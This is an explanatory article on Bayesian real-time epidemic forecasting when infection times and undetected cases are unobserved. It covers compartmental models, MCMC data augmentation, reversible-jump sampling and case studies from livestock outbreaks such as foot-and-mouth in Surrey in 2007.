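# Real-time Bayesian epidemic forecasting when a key input is unmeasured

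## What must an epidemic forecast know that nobody can measure?

Real-time epidemic forecasting means predicting, during an outbreak, how many more people, animals or farms will become infected, and when. Forecasters usually fit a transmission model, a mathematical description of how infection passes between hosts, to the cases found so far and then run it forward. Fitting is difficult because surveillance captures only some of what drives the spread. In the Bayesian approach, forecasters give every unknown quantity a probability distribution, narrow those distributions with whatever data they have, and carry the remaining uncertainty into the forecast. Researchers have used this approach for COVID-19, foot-and-mouth disease, and a blood disease of New Zealand cattle thought to be spread by a tick that nobody had counted nationally.

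Suppose a forecaster is six weeks into an outbreak of a livestock disease and has only the dates on which vets confirmed infection on each farm. To simulate the coming month, the forecaster needs to know which farms are infected now, including those no vet has visited, and how long each has been infected. The forecaster also needs the rate at which one farm infects another, and some idea of whether that rate will hold. The confirmation dates give none of this directly, and each comes days or weeks after the infection itself. Britton and Giardina (2014), in *Introduction to statistical inference for infectious diseases*, count this gap in the data as one of two main reasons why epidemics are harder to analyse than most things statisticians study. The other is that one person's risk of infection depends on who else has the disease, while most standard statistical theory assumes independent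 events.

### The transmission model

Most forecasting models sort a population into compartments. In the susceptible-exposed-infectious-removed (SEIR) model, individuals start as susceptible (S). They become exposed (E) when they catch the infection but cannot yet pass it on. They then become infectious (I) and are finally removed (R) by recovery with immunity, death or, for livestock, culling. Models without the exposed stage are called SIR models.

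Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for Online Inference in Stochastic Epidemic Models*, run the model forward in steps of length $\delta t$ and draw the number of people who make each move at random:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{S to E:}\quad & \mathrm{Bin}\left(S_t,\; 1-e^{-\beta_t (I_t/N)\,\delta t}\right)\\
\text{E to I:}\quad & \mathrm{Bin}\left(E_t,\; 1-e^{-\sigma\,\delta t}\right)\\
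\text{I to R:}\quad & \mathrm{Bin}\left(I_t,\; 1-e^{-\gamma\,\delta t}\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of successes in $n$ tries that each succeed with probability $p$, $N$ is the population size, and $\beta$ is the transmission rate. The average incubation period is $1/\sigma$ and the average infectious period is $1/\gamma$. An event with a constant rate has probability $1-e^{-\text{rate}\times\text{time}}$ of happening at least once in the given time, and this value stays between 0 and 1 however long the time step is.

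The quantity $\beta I/N$ in the top line is the infectious pressure, the total rate at which a susceptible individual is exposed to infection. In a town of 10,000 with 20 infectious people and $\beta = 0.3$ per day, the pressure is 0.0006 per day. The expected number of new infections tomorrow is therefore about six, though anything from two to eleven would be unremarkable. Because each person's risk is so small, a Poisson draw with mean six gives practically the same answer as the binomial, and many modellers use it. In a city of a million with 2,000 infectious people, the pressure is identical, but the expected count is 600 and the typical deviation is about 24, or 4%, compared with about 40% in the town.

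When the units are farms scattered over a country, the pressure differs from one to the next. Jewell and Brown (2015), in *Bayesian data assimilation provides rapid decision support for vector-borne diseases*, write the pressure on a susceptible cattle herd $j$ as a sum over the infected herds:

$$\lambda_j(t)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{infected}}\beta_{ij}(t)$$

Each term $\beta_{ij}$ depends on the distance between the two herds, the animals moved from one to the other, and how vulnerable herd $j$ is at that time of year. For the foot-and-mouth outbreaks in the UK in 2001 and in Miyazaki, Japan, in 2010, *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks* adds a background term to the sum for infection from no identified farm, and gives a separate transmission rate to farms with a confirmed infection that are still awaiting culling. In both versions the sum runs over every infected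 farm, detected or not, so the forecaster needs some estimate of the undetected infections to compute the risk to even one healthy farm.

The reproduction number (R, unfortunately the same letter as the removed compartment) is the average number of new infections caused by one infected individual. Someone who infects others at rate $\beta$ for an average time $1/\gamma$ causes $\beta/\gamma$ infections while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and epidemiologists write this starting value as $R_0$. Above 1 an epidemic can take off; at or below 1 it dies out. R then changes as immunity builds up and behaviour shifts, and some models work with the changing value $R_t$ directly. The renewal model, which Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, explain at length, sets expected cases today to

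$$E[C_t]=R_t\sum_{u}C_{t-u}\,\omega_u$$

where $\omega_u$ is the probability that a secondary case appears $u$ days after the case that caused it. If half of secondary cases appear after two days and $R_t=2$, then each case from the day before yesterday adds one expected case today.

### Why the model needs chance

Replacing each random draw with its average makes the model deterministic, so each set of parameters gives one smooth curve. *Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009) includes an example where the deterministic and random versions give different results. In the deterministic version, with $R_0=1.5$ and 1% of a community infected at the start, 58.3% of the community has always had the disease by the end. In the random version, starting from one case among 1,000 people, the disease usually infects almost nobody.

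Let $q$ be the probability that a chain of infections started by one case dies out. At these rates, the first case either recovers before infecting anyone (probability 0.4), which ends the chain, or infects somebody first (probability 0.6). An infection leaves two infectious people, whose chains must both die out, so $q = 0.4 + 0.6q^2$. The smaller solution is the correct one, $q = 2/3$, which is $1/R_0$. Britton simulated 10,000 of these epidemics, and 67.8% of them died out. With ten initial cases, all ten chains must die out, and the probability falls to under 2%.

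Chance matters most at the beginning of an epidemic, but it also matters at the end. *Regional factors determine the feasibility of an elimination strategy* (2026) uses a deterministic model and acknowledges that its infectious compartments can shrink without limit but never reach zero, so an outbreak that should have ended can regrow from a fraction of one infected person. A deterministic curve is a good approximation in the middle of a large epidemic. *Modelling the Stochastic Importation Dynamics and Establishment of Novel Pathogenic Strains* (2024) describes a way to combine random and deterministic models, using a random process until cases are numerous and a deterministic curve afterwards. The date of the switch is random, so chance events early on still shift the later curve in time.

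Forecasters who skip all this can be badly overconfident. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, generated 500 artificial outbreaks at each of three noise levels from a random model with a known $R_0$, then fitted a deterministic model to each. When they fitted it to the running total of cases, a common practice at the time, their nominal 99% intervals contained the true $R_0$ only about 25% of the time. This low coverage probably comes more from using running totals than from the deterministic model. Each total contains the one before it, so the errors are not independent, but the fitting method assumes they are. The deterministic model also leaves out chance in transmission, so the forecast's uncertainty grows far too slowly as the forecast extends further ahead.

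### From prior to forecast

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the fixed but unknown numbers in the model such as $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and $y$ stands for the data. Bayesian forecasting needs four probability distributions.

The prior, $p(\theta)$, expresses what the forecaster believes about the parameters before seeing the outbreak's data. *Hidden Markov Individual-level Models of Infectious Disease Transmission* (Douwes-Schultz, Deardon and Schmidt, 2026) uses one for a norovirus outbreak among 89 hospital nurses, 28 of whom had symptoms. Norovirus incubates for one to two days, so the paper centres the prior for the daily chance that an infected nurse first shows symptoms on 0.4, which corresponds to an average incubation of 1.5 days.

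The likelihood, $p(y\mid\theta)$, is the probability of the observed data if the parameters had the value $\theta$. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihood and prior to give the posterior distribution, what the forecaster should believe after combining the two:

$$p(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

The denominator does not involve $\theta$ and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

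The predictive distribution is the forecast itself. It averages the model's simulated futures over everything the posterior leaves open, including the present state of the epidemic, $x_T$ (who is susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed today):

$$p(y_{\text{future}}\mid y)=\int p(y_{\text{future}}\mid x_T,\theta)\;p(x_T,\theta\mid y)\;dx_T\,d\theta$$

In practice, forecasters approximate this integral by simulation. They draw one combination of parameters and present state from the posterior, simulate one future from it, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results combines process noise, which is the chance in who infects whom, with parameter uncertainty, which comes from not knowing $\theta$.

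The posterior is easy to compute when the records are complete. *Pair-based estimators of infection and removal rates for stochastic epidemic models* (Temple and Terhorst, 2026) gives the formulas for an SIR model. If ten cases were infectious for a total of 50 days and the prior is weak, the posterior for the removal rate $\gamma$ centres on roughly 10/50, or 0.2 per day. The transmission rate is estimated similarly, by dividing the number of infections after the first case by the total time infectious people spent exposing susceptible ones. Both calculations need the date on which each case became infectious, which is usually not recorded in a real outbreak.

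### Hidden states and observations

The standard way to write down a model with empty columns is the state-space form. It has three parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_0 &\sim p(x_0\mid\theta) && \text{initial state}\\
x_t &\sim p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},\theta) && \text{transition rule}\\
y_t &\sim p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta) && \text{observation rule}
\end{aligned}
$$

The state $x_t$ consists of latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly. In an SEIR model they are the compartment counts, and the transition rule is the set of binomial draws above. The observation rule describes surveillance. In King and colleagues' Ebola model, the number of cases reported in a week varies around $\rho H_t$ because of observation noise, where $H_t$ is the number of people who actually became infectious that week and $\rho$ is the reporting fraction, the share of infections that appear in the case data. Because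 the two rules are separate, a forecaster who learns of a testing backlog can change the observation rule without changing the transition rule.

### Four kinds of missing input

An epidemic forecast first needs the times of infection, which are missing for almost every outbreak. Suppose an analyst knows only when each case recovered or was isolated, and fills in the missing exposure between each pair of cases with its average value under the model. Temple and Terhorst show that if the outbreak has reached the whole population, the estimate of $R_0$ is then exactly 2, for any disease and any assumed infectious period. Other methods of filling in the exposure do better, but the result shows how little information the recovery and isolation dates carry by themselves. In their simulations, complete infectious periods for even a few tens of cases substantially improved the estimated infection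 rate.

The missing dates matter much less once an outbreak is over. Britton and Giardina estimate $R_0$ from the final fraction infected, $z$, alone, as $-\ln(1-z)/z$, so a final fraction of 58.3% gives an $R_0$ of 1.5. In a population that mixes evenly, knowing every infection and recovery time would shrink the standard error by only 10–15% for some common parameter values. But this formula gives only the ratio $\beta/\gamma$, not the speed of the epidemic, and a forecaster in week six doesn't yet know the final fraction.

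A forecast also needs to know how many current infections nobody has detected. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models* (2026) notes that an individual with no recorded infection is either uninfected or infected and unreported. Douwes-Schultz and colleagues estimated the number of undetected infections in an experiment in which insects spread a virus among 520 pepper plants. Over 14 weeks, 327 plants developed symptoms and 193 did not. They estimated that 94 of the 193 had the virus anyway (95% interval 58 to 133), some because they never develop symptoms and some because they caught it too late to show them in that time. Ignoring these hidden infections also distorts the parameter estimates. If all 193 plants are assumed to have escaped infection, the estimated chance that an infectious plant infects a neighbour half a metre away within two weeks drops from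 39% to 19%, probably because so many of the hidden infections were right beside known ones.

Sometimes the missing input is a driver of transmission that lies outside the case data. The New Zealand cattle epidemic was caused by a strain of the blood parasite *Theileria orientalis*, which needs a carrier to get from one animal to another. By August 2014 vets had found it in 633 herds. Entomologists had studied the suspected tick closely in the laboratory, but no national data existed on how many of these ticks there were or where they lived. A region with few cases might have few ticks, or it might have plenty of ticks but not yet have received an infected animal. Both situations would produce the same case list but lead to opposite forecasts. Jewell and Brown treated tick occurrence in each of 72 regions as an unknown parameter to infer from other evidence.

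Finally, the transmission rate varies over time as people take precautions, schools close, and the weather changes. To allow for this, forecasters can move the rate out of $\theta$ and into the hidden state, with its own transition rule. A common choice is a random walk, in which today's value equals yesterday's plus a small random change. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) tracks $R_t$ through a COVID-19 wave of the BA.2 variant and beyond. The estimate rose back above 1 in late May and peaked at about 1.15 in early June, ahead of the rise in reported cases.

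Estimating how the transmission rate has changed is easier than predicting how it will change. *Efficient sequential Bayesian inference for state-space epidemic models using ensemble data assimilation* (2025) reports two-week-ahead forecasts of the 2022 US mpox outbreak that held the transmission rate fixed over the forecast period. Around the peak, these forecasts did worse on every measure than an autoregression, a formula that extrapolates from recent counts without modelling how the disease spreads. The fixed rate is a likely cause, though peaks are hard for any method to forecast. During the final decline, when transmission was steadier, every observation fell inside the model's 95% interval.

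### Why the detection dates have no usable likelihood

Bayes' rule needs $p(y\mid\theta)$, the probability of the detection data alone. The state-space model supplies the probability of the data together with one particular hidden history, so the forecaster has to add up over all the histories that could have produced the data:

$$p(y_{1:T}\mid\theta)=\sum_{x_{0:T}}p(x_0\mid\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},\theta)\,p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta)$$

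Each term is easy to compute, but there are too many of them. In the pepper experiment, the researchers checked the plants seven times, once every two weeks. A plant that starts healthy and never shows symptoms could have gone through those seven periods in 29 ways. It could have escaped infection (1 way), caught the virus in one period and stayed infectious (7 ways), or caught it in one period and died in a later one (21 ways). For 193 such plants, that makes $29^{193}$ joint histories, or about $10^{282}$.

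The sum does not split into one sum per plant, because the chance that a plant catches the virus depends on which of its neighbours were infectious at the time, and that is hidden too. Britton and Giardina warn about this dependence. If the plants were independent, the sum would split into 193 sums of 29 terms each, and a laptop would finish instantly.

A standard way to handle hidden states is to step through time with a table of transition probabilities instead of listing whole histories. For an epidemic, the table needs a row and a column for every joint state of the population. With three possible states for each of $N$ plants, that is $3^N$ rows and $3^N$ columns, as Douwes-Schultz and colleagues point out, and for 520 plants $3^N$ is about $10^{248}$. Models that track only compartment totals have far fewer states, but still too many for this method. An SEIR model of a town of 10,000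 has about 170 billion possible combinations of the four counts.

In continuous time the sum becomes an integral over every infection date, with one dimension per case, and Temple and Terhorst note that it has no closed form. *Bayesian Non-Parametric Inference for Infectious Disease Data* (2014) attributes the difficulty to the shape of the region of integration as well as the number of dimensions. Nobody can catch the disease at a moment when no one else is infectious, so moving one case's infection date can make another's impossible. If contacts between individuals also change and are only partly recorded, the hidden histories include those contacts too. *A Complete-Data Likelihood for Epidemic Processes on Partially Observed Dynamic Networks* (2026) concludes that exact calculation is then infeasible except in highly simplified cases.

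Simulating at random and counting the runs that match the data also fails, because almost no simulated epidemic will reproduce six weeks of detections farm by farm. Forecasters therefore avoid computing the sum exactly. With data augmentation, they treat the missing events as unknowns and sample them along with the parameters, so they only need the complete-data likelihood, which is easy to compute. With particle filters, they estimate the sum from many simulated epidemics, reweighting them against the data at each step to keep them close to what surveillance recorded.

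## How are infection times and undetected cases reconstructed?

When only detection dates are known, data augmentation starts by guessing an infection date for each detected case. Once these dates are treated as known, the likelihood has a formula and estimating the transmission rate is routine. The new rate makes some of the guessed dates less plausible, so the algorithm revises them. A computer repeats this cycle many thousands of times, accepting or rejecting each revision at random, with probabilities chosen so that the resulting combinations of infection dates and parameters are draws from their joint posterior distribution. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores a distribution through a long random sequence where each step depends only on the one before.

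Gamado, Marion and Porphyre (2017) used the method in *Data-Driven Risk Assessment from Small Scale Epidemics* to study an outbreak of classical swine fever in East Anglia in 2000. They trace it to Gibson and Renshaw's *Estimating parameters in stochastic compartmental models using Markov chain methods* (1998) and O'Neill and Roberts's *Bayesian inference for partially observed stochastic epidemics* (1999). Before then, according to Jewell (2011) in *InFER*, statisticians could estimate $R_0$ fairly easily but had trouble estimating infection and removal rates together because of the missing data.

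### The likelihood once the gaps are filled

Jewell, Kypraios and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian Analysis for Emerging Infectious Diseases*, give the complete-data likelihood for an epidemic among farms. Let $I_j$ be the day farm $j$ caught the infection, $D_j$ the day vets detected it, and $T$ today. The infectious pressure $\lambda_j(t)$ is the sum over infected farms from the previous section, with a background term and a lower rate for farms already under restrictions. In slightly simplified notation, the likelihood is

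$$
L=\prod_{j\neq 1}\lambda_j(I_j)\;\times\;\exp\left(-\int_{I_1}^{T}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{susceptible}}\lambda_j(t)\,dt\right)\;\times\prod_{\text{detected}}f(D_i-I_i)\prod_{\text{undetected}}\bar F(T-I_i)
$$

The product of pressures has one factor for each infected farm except the first, whose infection the model takes as given. If a history has a farm catching the disease on a day when nothing infectious was nearby, that farm's factor is very small.

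The exponential is the probability that each susceptible farm avoided infection up to time $I_j$ if it caught the disease, or throughout the epidemic so far if it has not.

The remaining factors concern the delay between infection and detection, which has probability density $f$. If vets have not yet found the infection, we know only that the delay is longer than $T-I_i$, and $\bar F$ is the probability of this.

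### Three farms

Suppose farm A is infectious from day 0 and infects each of the other farms at a rate of 0.1 a day. Only A can infect B or C. Detection follows infection at a constant rate of 0.2 a day, so the average delay is five days. On day 10 vets find the infection on farm B, but they have found nothing on farm C.

If B caught the infection on day $s$, it first avoided infection for $s$ days, then caught it, then went undetected for $10-s$ days until vets found it. Multiplying the three pieces gives

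$$
e^{-0.1s}\times 0.1\times 0.2\,e^{-0.2(10-s)}\;\propto\;e^{0.1s},\qquad 0\le s\le 10.
$$

The integral of $e^{0.1s}$ from 0 to 10 is $10(e-1)\approx 17.18$, and the integral of $s\,e^{0.1s}$ over the same range is 100. The mean infection day is therefore $100/17.18\approx 5.8$, so the expected delay is 4.2 days instead of five. A could not have infected B before day 0, so the delay cannot exceed ten days, and that limit alone would reduce the average to 3.4. But B was exposed to A from day 0, which makes an early infection more likely and raises the average to 4.2.

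Farm C has two possible histories. It may have avoided infection for all ten days, with probability $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$. Or it caught the infection on some day $s$ and vets have missed it so far, with probability

$$
\int_0^{10}0.1\,e^{-0.1s}\,e^{-0.2(10-s)}\,ds=0.1\,e^{-2}\times 17.18\approx 0.233.
$$

The chance that C is already infected is $0.233/(0.233+0.368)$, or about 39%.

This figure depends heavily on how quickly vets detect infections. If they found them half as fast, at 0.1 a day, the chance would be 50%. At 0.4 a day it would be 24%. The chance also depends on timing, and falls to about 8% if the authorities cull A on day 10 and C still shows nothing on day 20.

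### Alternating between parameters and dates

These integrals were easy because B and C did not affect each other, whereas farms in a real epidemic do. MCMC avoids the integrals because it uses only the ratio of two likelihoods, which can be computed from the complete-data formula.

B's infection date is currently set to day 4. The computer picks a new date at random between 0 and 10, say day 7. The likelihood ratio is $e^{0.7}/e^{0.4}\approx 1.35$, which is above 1, so the computer accepts the move. A move from day 7 to day 4 has ratio 0.74, so the computer accepts it with probability 74% and otherwise keeps day 7. After many such proposals, the dates visited follow the $e^{0.1s}$ curve.

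The transmission rate $\beta$ and the detection rate $\nu$ can also be treated as unknown. If B was infected on day 4 and C is still healthy, A exposed B for four days and C for ten. One infection in 14 farm-days of exposure puts $\beta$ near 0.07 a day, and one six-day delay between infection and detection puts $\nu$ near 0.17 a day, both with wide uncertainty. The computer draws values for both rates, redraws B's infection date $s$ from a density proportional to $e^{(\nu-\beta)s}$, and repeats these two steps.

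In real farm models, though, the transmission parameters enter the pressure in complicated ways and have no standard distribution to draw from. Jewell and colleagues therefore propose new values for all of them together and accept or reject as above. The size and direction of the proposals matter a great deal, and tuning them by hand for 16 parameters would take too long during an outbreak. They use an adaptive version of the method, which adjusts the proposals as it runs to match the spread and correlations of the values already visited.

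### Why the chain can get stuck

*A Complete-Data Likelihood for Epidemic Processes on Partially Observed Dynamic Networks* argues that a sampler of this kind targets the correct posterior, provided its moves can alter every part of the hidden history. It also predicts that the chain will mix slowly when observations are sparse. A slowly mixing chain takes a long time to move between plausible regions of the posterior, so it can appear to have converged when it has covered only some of them.

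When the chain moves slowly, the usual cause is that the infection dates and the detection rate depend on each other. If the current detection rate is low, the algorithm fills in early infection dates. Early dates mean long delays from infection to detection, and long delays imply a low detection rate, so each update changes the values only slightly.

Jewell and colleagues' analysis of the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Cumbria illustrates the size of the problem. Of 5,378 farms, 1,021 became infected, and only the slaughter dates were available. The posterior for the average time from infection to slaughter ranged from roughly 6 to 9.5 days. But once all 1,021 infection dates are filled in, they determine that average to within about 1.6%, or an eighth of a day. A chain that takes undirected steps of about that size needs several hundred of them to cross the range, even if it resamples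 every infection date at each step.

The remedy is a re-parameterisation called non-centring. In the three-farm example, it replaces B's infection date with $U=\nu\times\text{delay}$, the length of the delay relative to the average. With the date at day 4 and $\nu=0.2$, the delay is six days and $U=1.2$. If the computer proposes $\nu=0.3$ and keeps $U$ fixed, the delay shrinks to four days and B's infection date moves to day 6. The dates and the rate change together, so they no longer restrict each other's movement.

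Moving all 1,021 infection dates at once would make the sampler reject most proposals, because many farms would change places in the order of infection and some would be infected before any farm near them. Jewell and colleagues instead moved the dates of a random 25% of farms at each iteration, a share they chose from a pilot run. On a simulated epidemic of 500 individuals, successive draws from this version were far less correlated than draws from the standard one. Temple and Terhorst are a bit more reserved, crediting algorithms of this kind with "some success", and propose their own sampler for records that lack an infection date or a removal date but never both.

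The $U$ values also help check the assumed delay distribution. If it is right, they should follow a known curve, and in the Cumbria fit they did. This is only a moderate test because the fitting draws the missing dates partly from that same distribution.

Some analysts avoid the problem by fixing the delay distribution in advance, as Jewell and colleagues did in a second analysis, of avian influenza. The chain then mixes better, but any error in the assumed delay directly affects the estimated number of undetected infections, as in the 24%, 39% and 50% figures for farm C.

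### Adding and deleting undetected infections

The number of infected farms is more or less known after an epidemic, but during one it has to be estimated too. This is awkward for ordinary MCMC because each undetected infection adds its own unknown infection date, so the number of unknowns keeps changing.

Reversible-jump MCMC allows for this with two extra moves. To add an infection, the computer picks one of the $n_S$ susceptible farms at random, draws a time since infection from some density $g$, and accepts the addition with probability

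$$
\min\left(1,\;\frac{L(\text{farm infected on day }s)}{L(\text{farm healthy})}\times\frac{n_S}{(m+1)\,g(T-s)}\right)
$$

where $m$ is the number of undetected infections already on the list. To delete one, it picks from the undetected infections on the list and uses the inverse ratio. The fraction on the right corrects for the fact that one move may be easier to propose than its reverse. The computer had one chance in $n_S$ of picking this farm, but it would have one chance in $m+1$ of picking it again for deletion.

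In the farm C example, there is one susceptible farm and no undetected infection on the list. If the algorithm draws the infection date uniformly over the ten days, then $g=1/10$ and the probability of accepting an addition is $e^{0.1s-1}$. It accepts a proposal that C was infected on day 6 with probability 67%. Averaged over all ten days, it accepts 63.2% of proposed additions, and it accepts every proposed deletion. The chain therefore has C infected for $0.632/1.632$ of its steps, or about 39%, which matches the integral.

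With thousands of farms, the output is a probability of hidden infection for each farm and a posterior distribution for the total number of hidden infections. Proposing hidden infections at farms chosen uniformly wastes computation in a large population, because most farms are far from any infected farm and the sampler will almost always reject those proposals. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Spatial Individual-Level Epidemic Models* describes a sampler that proposes hidden infections more often at places and times where the current infection probability is high.

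Jewell and colleagues tested the moves on a simulated avian influenza epidemic, so they knew which farms were infected and when. The simulation covered 8,636 British poultry farms, 375 of which became infected over 77 days. They then analysed only what surveillance would have recorded by each of three dates.

| Day | Farms detected | Farms infected but undetected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 10 | 15 |
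| 25 | 61 | 13 |
| 50 | 290 | 40 |

On day 14, hidden infections outnumbered known ones, and the analysis overestimated the hidden number. Jewell and colleagues attribute the overestimate, which later disappeared, to uncertain parameters and deliberately cautious priors. The error matters because control measures have the most influence early in an epidemic. The researchers recommend putting as much expert knowledge as possible into the priors before an outbreak starts.

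### Foot-and-mouth disease in Surrey, 2007

A real outbreak soon offered a chance to do that, when foot-and-mouth disease appeared in Surrey in August 2007. It was much smaller than the 2001 epidemic, with 2,610 animals slaughtered compared with 6.5 million, but no one knew that at the time. Vets found infection on nine farms, on days 0, 4, 40, 40, 41, 45, 49, 52 and 58 after the first detection. The authorities culled the animals on each farm within about two days of detection, and also those on 21 other farms that contact tracing had identified as dangerous contacts.

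Vets usually find foot-and-mouth on a farm within a week or two, so the gap between day 4 and day 40 needs an explanation. Unless the virus arrived a second time from outside, either one farm carried it unnoticed for weeks or several farms passed it along in turn.

In *Predicting infected but undetected infections during the 2007 Foot-and-Mouth Disease outbreak* (2008 working paper, published in a journal in 2009), Jewell, Keeling and Roberts described a method for predicting which farms might be infected but undetected at any given time. They presented it as an alternative to contact tracing, which takes more staff than the authorities can spare in a fast epidemic.

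The data for each farm included its location, its numbers of cattle and sheep (pigs counted as sheep) and, where relevant, its detection and cull dates. The transmission rate between two farms rose with the number of animals on each and fell with the distance between them. In *Foot-and-Mouth Disease 2007* (Jewell and Roberts, 2023), a farm became infectious exactly four days after catching the virus, and the prior for the time from infection to detection had a mean of 7.5 days. On average, then, a farm could infect others for only three or four days before vets found it.

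Nine detections are too few to determine a transmission model, so the priors came from an earlier Bayesian analysis of the 2001 epidemic. This is sensible, but it assumes that farms in Surrey in 2007 passed on the virus much as farms had six years earlier, before the industry had experienced a major epidemic. Jewell's talk shows the posterior for one transmission parameter on six dates from 13 September to 5 October, the first five of which match new detections. The 2007 analysis also estimated an infection date for every detected farm and the probability that each apparently healthy farm had a hidden infection. Jewell and Roberts mapped these probabilities for the days just after the detection on day 41.

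Jewell, Keeling and Roberts concluded that the approach gave meaningful results despite little data and high statistical uncertainty. But the outbreak was too small to check whether the probabilities were accurate. For example, checking whether one in ten farms with a 10% probability of infection is actually infected requires testing many such farms.

Simulated outbreaks of avian influenza give some indication of how useful such a map is. Jewell used them to compare ways of deploying a team that could visit 15 farms a day within 10 km of known infections. In the simulations, the test was perfect and the authorities culled positive farms within 24 hours.

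| Surveillance strategy | Mean farms culled | Upper 95% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for farmers to report | 74.9 | 723 |
| Visit farms at random | 42.7 | 666 |
| Visit farms with the highest estimated probability | 18.7 | 417 |
| Same, with contact-tracing data added | 7.04 | 186 |

Jewell labelled these results speculative. The means look impressive, but the upper limits stay in the hundreds, so a bad outbreak is still possible under each of the four strategies. The simulated epidemics also presumably followed the same kind of model as the analysis, which makes the test easier. Gamado and colleagues tested harder conditions by fitting outbreaks with the wrong rule for how transmission falls with distance. With the right rule, inference was reliable even for small outbreaks. But the estimated risk to each farm depended strongly on the rule chosen, and the usual criterion for comparing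 models was not very reliable at picking the right rule. A check based on latent residuals, quantities like the $U$ values above, did better.

### Assuming that vets found every infected farm

Analysts can avoid most of this reconstruction by assuming that the list of infected farms is complete. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007) did so for 2,013 infected farms in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*. They used the official infection dates, which vets had estimated from the age of the lesions on sick animals. The authorities had also culled 7,457 farms where nobody had diagnosed the disease, many because they bordered an infected farm or had had contact with one. Chis Ster and Ferguson assumed that none of these farms had been infectious, even if some had been infected.

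No data were missing, so the likelihood was complete. The MCMC chain explored at most eight parameters and converged within 5,000 to 20,000 iterations, and Chis Ster and Ferguson report no trouble with slow mixing. They say MCMC was not strictly necessary under their assumption, but they used it so that later work could relax that assumption.

*Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* (Handel, Bronsvoort and colleagues, 2011) reports that the authorities identified 172 infected farms in Devon during the 2001 epidemic. Afterwards they took blood samples on 4,407 of the roughly 4,500 remaining sheep farms and found ten more that had been infected without anyone noticing. Missing about 5% of infected farms seems tolerable for a retrospective study, but the detected farms were more likely to have cattle and to be close to another infected farm. Leaving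 out the missed farms therefore probably makes sheep look a little too resistant and transmission a little too local. Chis Ster and Ferguson's baseline estimate that a cow was 6.9 times as susceptible as a sheep may be somewhat high for this reason.

The assumption fails during an outbreak. Firestone, Hayama and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Transmission network reconstruction for foot-and-mouth disease outbreaks incorporating farm-level covariates* that 15 farms (95% interval 11 to 30) already had the virus when Japan detected foot-and-mouth disease in Miyazaki on 20 April 2010. They used dates, locations and virus genomes from 104 of the 292 farms that eventually became infected. The estimated time from infection to sampling had a median of 9.7 days, but on one farm it was almost 33. A forecast made that day from detected farms alone would have started with about a fifteenth of the estimated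 number of infected farms.

In a growing epidemic, vets have not yet found many of the infected farms, but by the end they have found nearly all of them. Chis Ster and Ferguson's shortcut is therefore defensible for estimating parameters from a finished epidemic but unsuitable for forecasting a live one.

### Running time and newer samplers

Reconstructing the hidden infections takes a lot of computation. Every proposed change to the transmission parameters requires recalculating the infection pressure from each infected farm on each farm it could have infected. In the simulated poultry epidemic, that is 375 times 8,636, or about 3.2 million pairs. Moving a single infection date takes much less computation because it changes only the pairs involving that farm, but there are hundreds of dates to move.

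Jewell and colleagues ran 100,000 iterations on this dataset in 4.5 hours, using a server with eight dual-core processors. Computing the sums in parallel had made their program ten times faster. That is quick enough for a daily briefing, provided the chain can be restarted whenever new detections come in. They expected serious difficulties above about 80,000 farms, and Great Britain had about 134,000 livestock farms in 2001. Computers have improved since 2009, but the steps of a chain must run in sequence, so only the work within each step can be split across processors.

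Recent research therefore aims to improve the proposals. *Non-centering for discrete-valued state transition models* (Neill, Lester and colleagues, 2025) extends non-centring from the delays to the epidemic itself. Its Rippler algorithm uses the transmission model to generate proposals, whereas the methods above use it only to accept or reject them.

Such a scheme gives each individual a fixed random number for each day, and infection occurs when the number is below that day's infection probability. Suppose a farm's number is 0.12. With one infectious neighbour infecting at a rate of 0.1 a day, the probability is $1-e^{-0.1}=0.095$, and the farm is not infected. If the computer changes the history so that a second such neighbour is infectious, the probability rises to 0.181 and the farm is infected. This may cause another farm to be infected the next day. A small change therefore spreads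 through the later history as it would in a real epidemic, so the proposed history is always possible under the model. In the older scheme, removing one infection can leave the farms it infected without a source.

Neill, Lester and colleagues applied the algorithm to antibiotic-resistant *E. coli* in Malawi. They compared it with reversible-jump MCMC and with a method that redraws one individual's entire disease history at a time, and found that it struck a good balance between mixing speed and the computation it required. *Non-centred Bayesian inference for discrete-valued state-transition models* (Neill, Chapman and Jewell, 2026) reports that the algorithm's advantage over the best existing methods appears as the number of disease states grows. A model that separates susceptible, exposed, infectious, detected and culled farms might benefit, although neither paper applied the algorithm to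 a national livestock epidemic in progress.

### Avian influenza in British poultry, 2022–23

Reversible-jump fitting remains in use for national outbreaks. Davis, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *A modelling assessment of the impact of control measures*, fitted a model to the H5N1 avian influenza season from October 2022 to September 2023. Their register had 48,660 poultry premises, 200 of them with confirmed infection. The model runs in one-day steps and fixes the time from infection to infectiousness at four days and the time from detection to culling at three. The time from infectiousness to detection differs between premises and has a gamma prior with fixed shape and scale and a mean of eight days. That leaves 16 parameters to estimate. After each parameter update, the algorithm makes a set number of attempts to change a detection delay, add an undetected infection or delete one.

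Davis and colleagues report good convergence, and fixing the delay distribution probably helped. They still describe the fitting as computationally intensive. For the end of the season, they estimated a median of two undetected infections. Later records showed none, which was within the prediction interval. But this was an easy test, since late September came after a quiet summer. Estimating the number in November, with cases climbing, would have been harder.

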